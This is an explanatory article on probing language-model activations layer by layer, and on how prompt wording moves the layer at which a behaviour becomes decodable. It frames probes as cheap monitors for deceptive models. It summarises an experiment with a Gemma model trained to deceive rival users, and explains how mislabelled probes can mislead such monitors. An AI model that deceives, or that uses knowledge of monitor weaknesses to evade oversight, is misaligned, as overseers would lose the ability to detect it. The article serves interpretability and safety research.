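# How prompt wording changes the layer at which a language model's behaviour can be decoded

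## What it means to find a behaviour at a layer

Probing tests what information a neural network carries at each stage of its computation. A researcher runs a language model on many inputs, records the numbers inside it, and trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict some property of the input or output from those numbers. If the probe does clearly better than chance on examples it has not seen, the property is *decodable* at that point in the network. Researchers repeat this layer by layer and report the depth at which truthfulness, sentiment or deception first becomes decodable. A probe takes little compute to run, so it might serve as an alarm for a deceptive model. The depth matters partly because whoever builds that alarm has to choose a layer to attach it to.

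The layer at which a behaviour can be decoded can change with the wording of the prompt. A model may give a short answer because the prompt begins with the word "Brief", because the prompt includes an instruction to keep things short, because several short answers came just before, or for no stated reason. The output can be the same in every case while the information is in different places in the network.

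### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (its embedding). Llama 3.1 8B, an open model common in probing studies, uses 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one token position as, in slightly simplified notation,

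h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h_0 is the embedding. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. An attention head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted average of information from them to the current position's stream.

A word in the prompt is readable at its own position before any layer has run, because h_0 there is that word's embedding. A later position, such as the last token of the prompt, holds no information about the word until an attention head copies it there, because attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. Elhage and colleagues note that, because layers add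 to the residual stream, information persists there unless a later layer actively deletes it. A probe that succeeds at layer 20 may therefore be detecting information that layer 1 added.

Some newer designs differ from this one. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes models that learn which earlier outputs to read from instead of using the fixed sum. The Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models below follow the standard design.

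### Probes and their scores

A linear probe takes the vector h from one layer and one position and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight and sums the results, b is a constant added to that sum, and the sigmoid function converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples with label 1 and low for the rest. The language model's own weights do not change. Each layer has its own probe, so a 32-layer model needs 32 sets of probe weights. For a numerical target, such as the length of an answer, researchers drop the sigmoid and fit an ordinary linear regression.

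Researchers prefer linear probes because a weighted sum can do little computation itself, so a high score suggests that the layer already represented the property in a simple form. But a probe can also score highly by memorising word identities, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, so careful researchers control for surface wording. Even when a probe can decode a property, the model may not use it.

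An even simpler method needs no training. The difference-in-means direction at a layer is

r = mean(h under condition A) − mean(h under condition B)

and the score of a new example is r·h. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, condition A is 450 harmful prompts, condition B is 450 harmless ones, and h comes from the last token. The researchers then rescale r to length 1.

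Many studies report the result as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, so it is as informative as a value near 1 if the sign of the probe's scores is flipped.

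### Layer curves

Probe performance plotted against layer gives a layer curve. The peak layer is where the curve is highest. The onset layer is the first layer at which the curve passes a stated threshold and stays above it. Here is an invented curve for a model with twelve layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

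The onset layer is 3 with a threshold of 0.70, 6 with 0.75, and 8 with 0.90. At the 0.75 threshold, the crossing at layer 4 does not count because the curve falls from 0.76 there to 0.74 at layer 5. Depending on the threshold, the onset on this one curve is anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds of the way up the network, so an onset layer means very little without its threshold. The curve peaks at layer 9, but layers 8 to 11 are all within 0.03 of the peak, and their order could easily change in a rerun on a small test set.

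Real curves also have dips. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that scores for reasoning dipped between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15, while toxicity and sentiment consolidated in later layers. The layer where scores peak also differs between models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models judged factual statements under truthful, neutral or deceptive instructions. Probes for the instructed answer did best around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

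The layer also depends on the property being decoded. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, trained probes to tell whether a text met its instruction, for nine kinds of instruction. Accuracy for word count, character count, JSON format (a notation for structured data) and leaving out a given word passed 0.9 within the first layers. Accuracy for sentiment, topic, formality and toxicity peaked in late layers. This order is roughly what one would expect if early layers represent surface features of the text. In the paper's JSON example, the correct answer has curly brackets and the incorrect one has none, so detecting a bracket is nearly enough to tell them apart.

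### Short answers, requested in different ways

A prompt family is a set of prompts that elicit a behaviour in the same manner. Take the behaviour of answering briefly, and one question:

| Prompt family | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare cue | "Brief: Why is the sky blue?" |
| Full instruction | "Answer the next question in one short sentence. Why is the sky blue?" |
| Demonstration prompt | "What causes tides? The Moon's gravity. What is rust? Iron oxide. Why is the sky blue?" |
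| No request | "Why is the sky blue?" |

A bare cue is a single word or token that elicits or marks the behaviour without describing it. A full instruction describes what the model should do in a sentence or more. A demonstration prompt gives worked examples without stating the task. Even without a request for brevity, some answers are short because the question is easy or the model is terse.

A model asked for a short answer may still give a long one. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) told three models to give a complete response within about 200 words. The instruction cut generated tokens by 68.4% in Qwen2.5-3B and by 17.5% in Mistral-7B. When they combined it with a rule for stopping generation early, Mistral's already short answers to mathematics questions grew from 183 tokens to 260. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language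 Models*, Hakim (2026) set tighter limits (under 50 words for mathematics, 10 for reading comprehension), and the large models' median answer fell from 197 tokens to 78.

### What the label records

Every probe needs labels, and "brief" could label at least three different things: which words were in the prompt, what the prompt asked for, or what the model did. On most natural examples they agree. They come apart in cases like these:

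| Prompt and answer | Contains "brief"? | Asks for a short answer? | Answer is short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brief: Why is the sky blue?", answered in 12 words | yes | yes | yes |
| The same prompt, answered in 150 words | yes | yes | no |
| "One sentence only: why is the sky blue?", answered in 15 words | no | yes | yes |
| "Explain at length what a lawyer's brief is", answered in 200 words | yes | no | no |
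| "What is the capital of France?", answered in one word | no | no | yes |

Suppose a researcher puts "Brief:" in front of 100 questions and leaves another 100 unchanged. The model gives short answers to 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. A probe that detects only the word "Brief" would identify the prompt perfectly. It would also predict whether the answer is short in 170 of the 200 cases (90 + 80), giving an accuracy of 85% and an AUROC of 0.85. Those scores would pass most thresholds for a detector of brevity, even though the probe detects nothing about how the model determines the length of its answer.

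Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the general formula for honest and deceptive instructions. Carried over to brevity, with equal numbers of prompts in each group, "was told to" agrees with "did" at the rate

½[(1 − b_unasked) + b_asked]

where each b is the share of short answers in that group. A perfectly obedient model that is never brief unasked brings this to 1. Jayabahu's name for complete agreement of this kind is perfect aliasing: when two labels match on every example used for fitting, those examples cannot show which of the two the probe has learned.

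His own experiment shows how badly this can mislead. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to a user who is an ally and falsely to one who is a rival. Each trial carries four labels: the true bit, the answer the task prescribes, the letter that encodes that answer, and the answer the model gave. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe fitted on ally trials alone, at the last layer of a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive through rewards, scored 0.006 AUROC for truth on rival trials. It looks as if the truth had vanished from the network. But the same probe, scored against the prescribed answer, must get 0.994, and a probe fitted on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. (That second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not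 deserve all the credit.)

Published probes differ in which label they use, and a probe's name does not always make the label clear. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, feed a model the same factual statement after an honest or a dishonest system prompt and train the probe to predict which prompt came first. That label tracks the wording of the system prompts as well as it tracks what the model was asked to do. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts probes to the answer tokens, on the grounds that the instruction itself would be "trivially separable as text". This precaution is sensible but partial, because attention can carry the instruction's content into the answer tokens.

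The "refusal direction" computed from harmful and harmless prompts is another case where the name and the label differ, because the prompts are labelled by the content of the request, not by whether the model refused. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction in the model GPT-OSS and found a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The two directions came from different tokens, but a similarity that low is a good reason to distinguish the content of the request from the model's response.

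A probe trained to predict the model's own behaviour may still be decoding the instruction. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) used probes on the first generated token to predict the actual length of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The correlation between predicted and actual length was near zero in the shallow layers and rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. They chose actual length to measure the model's behaviour rather than its understanding of the instruction. However, the prompts asked for specific lengths between 128 and 512 words, and the answers of a roughly obedient model will track the requested length, so a probe that decoded only the request would also do well. The version of the model with the highest probe correlation was also the most obedient, which fits either explanation.

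Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, come closer to the no-request case. They gave Llama-3.1-8B school mathematics problems without specifying an answer length, then predicted the length from the last token of the prompt, using all layers at once. The average error was 42.3 tokens, against 58.7 for always guessing the median. A regression using only the prompt's length and vocabulary had an error of 50.5, about half the improvement. Surface wording can therefore predict a behaviour even when nobody has requested it. When the prompt told the model to count down from a given number, which fixes the answer's length, the probe's error dropped to 5.3 tokens, against 150.2 for the median. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, labelled answers by whether the model had complied, but the direction they found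 was still more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty.

### Has the behaviour moved?

The way a prompt supplies a fact can greatly change the layer at which a probe first decodes it. When Jayabahu wrote the secret bit into the prompt, a probe could read it by layer 4. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The two results come from differently prepared versions of Gemma-2-9B, so the preparation may also have affected the gap. Still, the gap is large and its direction makes sense, because the model has to compute an inferred bit before a probe can read it, while a stated bit only has to be moved to the token being read.

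A hypothetical study of brief answers might find an onset at layer 2 for prompts with "Brief:" and at layer 11 for prompts with no request for brevity. The cue may cause the model to determine the answer's length nine layers earlier. Or the model may determine the length around layer 11 in both cases, and the layer-2 probe may only be detecting the word "Brief" in the residual stream. Both explanations could produce identical layer curves. The labels may also differ, since the first prompt family can be labelled by the cue, while the second has no request and must be labelled by answer length. Each family also has its own fitted probe weights, so the two curves may not measure the same quantity. A difference in onset layer between prompt families could therefore mean that the behaviour has moved, or only that the probe is detecting a different cue.

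## How a single cue word becomes readable in the first layers

Replacing the cue word in "Brief: Why is the sky blue?" with a neutral word gives a prompt such as "Query: Why is the sky blue?" Before the first layer runs, the two prompts differ at a single position (or a few, if the tokenizer splits a word into pieces), and a probe given that position can tell them apart perfectly. Researchers more often give the probe the last token of the prompt or the average over all its tokens. In both cases, one can work out beforehand what the probe can find at the embedding layer.

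### The last token

Suppose every prompt in a study ends in a question mark. At the embedding layer, the vector at the last position is the embedding of "?", whatever words came before it. The probe therefore gives every prompt the same score, regardless of its weights or how much data it was trained on. Each comparison between a cued and an uncued prompt is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The result depends on the embedding containing no information about position. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models meet this condition because they encode position inside attention. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so if its cued prompts were one token longer than the others, a last-token probe could detect the difference in length before any layer had run.

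Attention in the first layer normally adds at least a trace of the cue to the last token's vector, because the softmax function gives every earlier token a weight above zero. When the prompts are otherwise identical, this trace is the only difference between the two groups, and a linear probe can amplify it with large weights. The layer curve for a cue can therefore go from 0.5 to 1 in a single layer.

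In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B-it to choose 1, 2 or 3 and score that many points, and told it that one of the choices would bring pain or pleasure. They gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or a phrase such as "very mild". At the last token, a probe separated pain from pleasure with an AUROC of 1.00 in the residual stream leaving the first layer (L0 in their numbering). For the stream entering each layer, they report the best score at L1, where the input is the same vector as the output of L0. Every prompt ends with the same request for a single digit, so the last token's embedding is the same in all of them, and a probe on the stream entering L0 must be at chance.

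The score of 1.00 is weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the wording. Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored each probe on the same prompts. Their templates yield only 18 distinct prompts for pain and 18 for pleasure, and a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can separate almost any labelling of 36 points, provided the vectors differ. The prompts also attach pain to option 3 and pleasure to option 2, so the probe could be using the digit. To check the effect of wording, they trained a classifier on word counts alone, which scored 0.741. That is oddly low, since each prompt contains either "pain" or "pleasure" and counting those two words should be enough for a perfect score. The baseline probably understates how well the wording alone predicts the label. Prompts that name an emotion have the same problem.

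Intensity mostly peaked later than the pain–pleasure distinction. For numerical pain ratings, a probe on the residual stream explained at most 65% of the variance, around L10, and a probe on the attention output explained at most 80%, at L15. For pleasure, the corresponding peaks were 64% at L12 and 83% at L10. These later peaks are expected if the model has to turn a numeral into a magnitude. But verbal pain intensity peaked at L1 to L3, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.74, while verbal pleasure intensity peaked at L9 to L15. Bianco and Shiller suggest that words like "mild" and "excruciating" give early layers enough information to rank the pain prompts, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the pleasure prompts use nearly the same words. With only eight verbal levels, the difference between 0.71 and 0.74 is about the smallest possible between two rank correlations. The study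 also covered only 16 of the model's 42 layers, so a peak at L15 may only reflect where the measurements stopped.

### When the copied cue starts to matter

A probe can detect a cue from a trace that may be too weak to change the model's output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a three-word trigger that makes a model switch languages. It used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Restoring every trigger token recovered about 100% of the effect from layer 0 onwards, so the embeddings already contained all the necessary information. The last trigger token acquired the signal only gradually, through attention heads in layers 3 to 7, none of which contributed more than 3%. Those layers appear to join word pieces into words and then combine the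 three words, steps that a one-token cue would not need.

Other cues have taken longer to become readable. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), information about a German trigger first appeared at an intermediate token in a model with 1 billion parameters, and reached the final trigger token only around layer 12. The researchers did not see this delay in larger models. Information about a French trigger gathered at the final token within the early layers, both in the 1-billion-parameter model and in one with 8 billion.

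The copied signal can also be very faint. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how a model reassembles a word that the tokenizer has split. Three attention heads in an early layer did most of the copying, and their output had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding direction of the whole word. A signal this faint may still be useful to the model, since its size moderately predicted whether the model reassembled the word (rank correlation 0.52). But a probe may start to detect a copied cue at the last token several layers before the cue is strong enough there to change the output.

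### The average over all tokens

Averaging gives a different result at the embedding layer, because the cue's own vector is part of the average. It is diluted by everything else in the prompt. Let the prompt have T tokens. Let Δ be the distance between the embeddings of "Brief" and the neutral word, and σ the standard deviation of ordinary tokens along the line joining those two embeddings. Assume the other words vary independently from prompt to prompt. Then:

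- Swapping one word moves the average by Δ/T.
- The average of T tokens has a standard deviation of about σ/√T.
- The separation between the groups, in standard deviations, is d′ = (Δ/T) ÷ (σ/√T) = Δ/(σ√T).

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a cue with Δ = 6σ, this gives:

| Tokens in prompt (T) | d′ | AUROC at the embedding layer |
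|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 144 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

(The cue's own position does not vary within a group, so √(T−1) would be more exact. That raises d′ to about 3.5 for four tokens and makes almost no difference for 36.)

With a threshold of 0.90, the cue's onset is at the embedding layer in prompts of four or nine tokens, but not in prompts of 36 tokens. The longer prompts may cross the threshold a few layers later, once attention has copied traces of the cue to many positions and these add up in the average. A researcher could therefore find different onset layers for the same word in short and long prompts, even if the model processes it the same way in both.

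The formula describes a probe that uses the direction between the two embeddings. A trained probe can do better by finding a direction along which ordinary words vary less. Fixed templates also help, because they reduce σ. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) put positive and negative adjectives into fixed templates and averaged the activations of Gemma 3 1B. The probe's accuracy was 1.000 at the embedding layer and stayed close to that in every later layer. None of the test adjectives had appeared in training, but "glorious" has an embedding close to that of "wonderful", so a probe trained on one can classify the other without any computation by the layers.

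### What happens to the word with depth

A cue word gets harder to read in later layers, at an uneven rate, even though information persists in the residual stream by default. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that, on ordinary text, probes on Llama-2-7B gradually became worse at identifying the current token and the ones before it, and better at predicting the next token. Accuracy on the current and earlier tokens dropped more sharply at the last token of a name or phrase.

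In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify each token from its own vector in models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for two properties of a word. One was its lexeme, meaning the dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and the other its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Here are the accuracies of their linear probes on English text for three of the models:

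| Model and property | Embedding | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, lexeme | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, inflection | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B, lexeme | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B, inflection | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lexeme | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inflection | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

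Gemma and Qwen show the same dip in the middle and partial recovery. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these constrain the words that follow, and lose word identity as the representation takes in more context. They also note that there are far more lexemes than inflections, so part of the gap may arise because lexemes are harder to predict. Distinguishing only "Brief" from "Query" is a much easier task than either of theirs, and a probe for it could plausibly stay near its maximum accuracy at every layer.

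As a control, Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. At Gemma-2-2B's embedding layer, the probe got about 91% of the random labels right, against 94% for the real lexemes. At half depth, the figures were 56% and 69%. They treat the small difference as a warning that lexeme probes mostly pick up surface correlations. A probe can therefore learn nearly any label attached to a cue word, whether or not the label is related to how the word affects the model's behaviour.

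In the middle layers, shared wording can still outweigh meaning in determining how close two sentences' vectors are, even though token probes are less accurate there. Rizwan and colleagues also compared triplets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Failures occurred throughout the models' depth, for both averaged and last-token vectors, and were most common in roughly the same middle layers where individual tokens were hardest to identify. The probes may be less accurate there because the model re-encodes the words in a form that a linear probe does not recover.

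### How one word can elicit a whole behaviour

A cue as slight as "Okay" can change how a model approaches a problem. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, worked with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training to follow instructions. They gave Olmo-3-7B mathematics problems, supplied the first word or so of its response, and let it continue. The prompt stayed the same throughout. They then counted responses containing checking phrases such as "let me verify":

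| Opening supplied | Correct answers | Median length (tokens) | Responses with checking phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 740 | 49% |
| Okay | 77% | 1,488 | 97% |
| To | 57% | 368 | 5% |
| Answer | 17% | 5 | 1% |
| Problem | 6% | 722 | 16% |

Each opening also included a full stop and a line or paragraph break. Longer responses have more chances to contain a checking phrase, but length doesn't explain the whole pattern, because responses that began with "Problem" were about as long as those with no supplied opening and contained such phrases a third as often. Random tokens after the paragraph break gave accuracies of only 33% to 47%, so the choice of word matters too. However, Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

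"Okay" does not describe checking or reasoning, so its effect must come from what the model learned in training. In the text used for a late stage of Olmo's training, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, machine-written examples of working through a problem. To test whether this association causes the effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that text and repeated the training stage. Accuracy with the opening "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay" (38.3%). The model trained on the unedited text had responded to "Chicken" on one algebra problem by inventing a question about chicken nuggets. In other contexts, the retrained model still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food.

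In a further edit, they replaced "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. Afterwards, "Think duck duck goose" gave 16.5% accuracy and "Think step by step" gave 14.9%, which suggests that part of a full instruction can also work as a learned cue.

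To see what the cue does inside the model, Wang and colleagues compared activations at layer 24 with a bank of 48,496 activations from training documents. For each sampled token of a response, they found the ten most similar vectors in the bank and counted how many came from reasoning traces. They chose layer 24 because this method identified a document's source correctly 67% of the time there and 63% of the time at layer 16. The comparison shows how long the cue's effect lasts, but not the layer at which it first appears, because it covers only layer 24. At the supplied cue, 92% of the neighbours came from reasoning traces, compared with 59% in responses without it. About a thousand tokens later, the shares were 71% and 64%.

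The cue worked only near the start of a response. "Okay" at the beginning of the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71% accuracy, against 38% without it. At the beginning of paragraphs three to six, accuracy was 23% to 30%, worse than leaving it out. Yet at layer 24 the word itself registered wherever it stood. These figures are the increase in the share of reasoning-trace neighbours over a matched continuation without the cue:

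| "Okay" inserted at | At the cue | 16 tokens later | 64 later | 256 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 2 | +0.86 | +0.36 | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Paragraph 3 | +0.65 | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Paragraph 4 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Paragraph 6 | +0.37 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

When a paragraph of ordinary web text began with "Okay", 79% of the neighbours at that token were reasoning traces, but eight tokens later only 5% were. A measurement at the cue itself would have suggested reasoning in text that contained none. Conversely, a probe on the last token of the prompt could not detect a cue that comes in the response, because attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens.

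The punctuation and spacing before the word also affect the model's behaviour. On a set of unsafe requests, Olmo refused 38% of the time when its response began with a space and "Okay,", and 82% when a full stop and paragraph break came before the same word. Harmful responses fell from 42% to 0.2%. A probe that generalised across both forms of "Okay" would give the two groups similar scores even though the model behaved very differently.

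### What an early onset can show

Leung ran a second experiment on Gemma 3 1B with a label that no single word reveals. The sentences were positive or negative, but half of them contained a negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Because the embeddings are averaged, a linear probe at the embedding layer can only add up a score for each word. If "wonderful" scores a, "terrible" scores c and "not" scores n, the positive phrases ("wonderful" and "not terrible") and the negative phrases ("terrible" and "not wonderful") both total a + c + n. Apart from small effects of length, the two groups therefore have the same average score whatever the weights, so the probe has nothing to learn from. Accuracy was 0.500 at the embedding layer, then rose unevenly to 1.000 at layer 8.

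The adjective and negation probes used the same model and method, and both reached 1.000. Only the negation curve shows the model combining information from different words. The negation probe could first read the result at layer 8, but information about it may exist earlier or elsewhere, so Leung does not conclude that the model computes negation at that layer.

An onset at the embedding layer means that the label was already readable from the words of the prompt. An onset one or two layers later, at a last token that all prompts share, also shows that attention has moved information about those words to that token, where later layers can use it. An early onset does not establish that the model has begun the behaviour, or ever will. "Chicken" was as easy to tell apart from other words before the training edit as after it, but only the retrained model responded to it by reasoning. In the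 hypothetical study of brief answers, prompts beginning with "Brief:" had an onset at layer 2. Prompts beginning with "Query:" would probably have an equally early onset against prompts with no cue, even if the answers were no shorter.

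## How a full instruction becomes a representation of the task

An instruction can need more layers than a cue because its meaning may depend on how its words combine. A probe can recognise the word "brief" at the embedding layer, but "do not be brief" means the opposite of what that word suggests. Suppose a linear probe is trained to classify "be brief", "be lengthy", "do not be brief" and "do not be lengthy" by requested length, using the sum of each instruction's word embeddings. As with Leung's negated adjectives, the probe can only add up one number per word: e for "be", s for "brief", l for "lengthy", and n for "do" and "not" together.

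| Instruction | Length requested | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| be brief | short | e + s |
| be lengthy | long | e + l |
| do not be brief | long | e + n + s |
| do not be lengthy | short | e + n + l |

To score "be brief" above "be lengthy", the probe needs s > l. To score "do not be lengthy" above "do not be brief", it needs l > s. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so no linear probe can separate the short requests from the long ones. This is the XOR (exclusive or) problem, because the prompt requests a long answer when it contains "not" or "lengthy" but not both.

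The AUROC here is exactly 0.5, whatever the weights. Pairing each short request with each long one gives four comparisons. Two of them are the ones above, and the probe gets one right and the other wrong, or ties both. The remaining two compare prompts that differ only in "do not", and whatever the sign of n, one again comes out right and the other wrong. Accuracy is a poorer guide, because a well-placed threshold still labels three of the four prompts correctly. (Averaging the embeddings can raise the AUROC to 0.75, since the prompts with "do not" are longer, but never to 1.)

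Some layer must therefore combine the words before a linear probe can succeed. Copying "not" to the position of "lengthy" is not enough if the vector there simply becomes the sum of the two. A nonlinear step has to follow, and a single unit in an MLP can supply it. Let x be 1 if the prompt contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and let y do the same for "lengthy". The unit

u = max(0, x + y − 1)

equals 1 only when both words are present. The quantity x + y − 2u is then 0 for both short requests and 1 for both long ones, so a linear probe that can read x, y and u separates them perfectly.

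Many instructions do not pose this problem. "Answer in one short sentence" contains the word "short", which a probe can detect at the embedding layer, as it would a cue. If every full instruction in a study contains such a word, the instructions and the cues may have equally early onsets, even if the model later processes them differently.

### Combining "not" with the word it negates

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with versions that lacked the negation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier at the position of "amphibian" could detect almost perfectly whether the prompt contained "not" by layer 4, by which point attention had moved information about that word there. The classifier had to identify only one word, so its success does not show that the model had computed the meaning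 of "not an amphibian".

Evidence of the combined meaning came from the last token of the prompt, where attention around layer 14 mattered most. When the researchers restricted that token's attention in those layers to itself and the first token, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply. They also translated the attention outputs into words with the logit lens, which applies the model's final next-token scoring step to a vector from earlier in the network. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". For more than 80% of the prompts, words of this kind were among the ten most promoted in at least one of the layers examined, most often layer 14.

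These two results come from different positions, so the ten layers between them do not measure how long the combination takes. The model may have finished combining the words at "amphibian" before layer 14 moved the result. The depth also varies between models. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports that the causal effect of negation peaked around layers 4 and 5 in that older, smaller model.

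Even when a model combines the words of a phrase correctly, it may still give the wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of negated prompts, although inserting the negation shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time. Attention in later layers promoted words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" for "not an amphibian". Blocking that attention raised accuracy to 67.8%. These prompts are all statements to complete, so the model may process an instruction like "do not be brief" differently, though that also requires it to combine words.

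### A representation at the end of the instruction

OLMo-2 models had formed a usable representation of the task by the end of the instruction in tests by Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), reported in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. The tests used pairs of instructions that apply to the same input, such as "state its comparative form" and "state its antonym" for an adjective. The researchers saved the residual stream at the instruction's final punctuation mark and copied it into a filler token placed before a query that had no instruction. The correct answer then rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The copied vector could not have depended on the query, because the query came later and tokens cannot attend to later ones.

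That representation was spread over several layers. Copying two layers together improved the ranking by more than the sum of the improvements from copying each one alone. When the instruction was to say whether an animal can fly, copying layers 3 and 7 of the 1-billion-parameter models worked well together but much less well separately. An experiment that intervenes on one layer at a time can therefore underestimate the importance of a layer that matters only in combination with another.

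Bigoulaeva and colleagues also paraphrased each instruction in their paired tasks 200 times. A linear probe identified the task with more than 98% accuracy in both base models and models further trained to follow instructions. This result is less informative than that of the copying experiment, because paraphrases of "state its antonym" will often contain "antonym" or "opposite".

They then traced which attention heads were on the strongest paths from the instruction's last token to the answer. For most of the paired tasks, nearly the same heads were active in the first two layers, but the active heads differed in later layers. They interpret this to mean that early layers build the task representation in much the same way for any instruction, and that the result then selects which later heads process the query. They could run this analysis only on the 1-billion-parameter models.

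### Function vectors

To produce an answer, the model needs information about the task at the last token of the prompt, and attention heads have to bring it there. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for identifying which heads matter for this, and applies it to demonstration prompts, such as a list of words with their opposites followed by a new word.

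1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head j ā_j.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations so that they no longer reveal the task. Run the model on a shuffled prompt and record the probability of the correct answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the output of head j replaced by ā_j. The change in probability is the head's causal indirect effect:

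 CIE(j) = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head j set to ā_j) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

4. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the highest values. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 20 for Llama 2 7B.
5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for one task. The sum, v = Σ ā_j, is the function vector for that task.

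If the replacement raises the correct answer's probability on a shuffled prompt from 0.10 to 0.12, the head's effect is 0.02. Most heads have an effect close to zero.

To test the function vector, the researchers added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The new prompt either had no examples or had shuffled ones. Average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples, was:

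| Model | Query alone | Query plus vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

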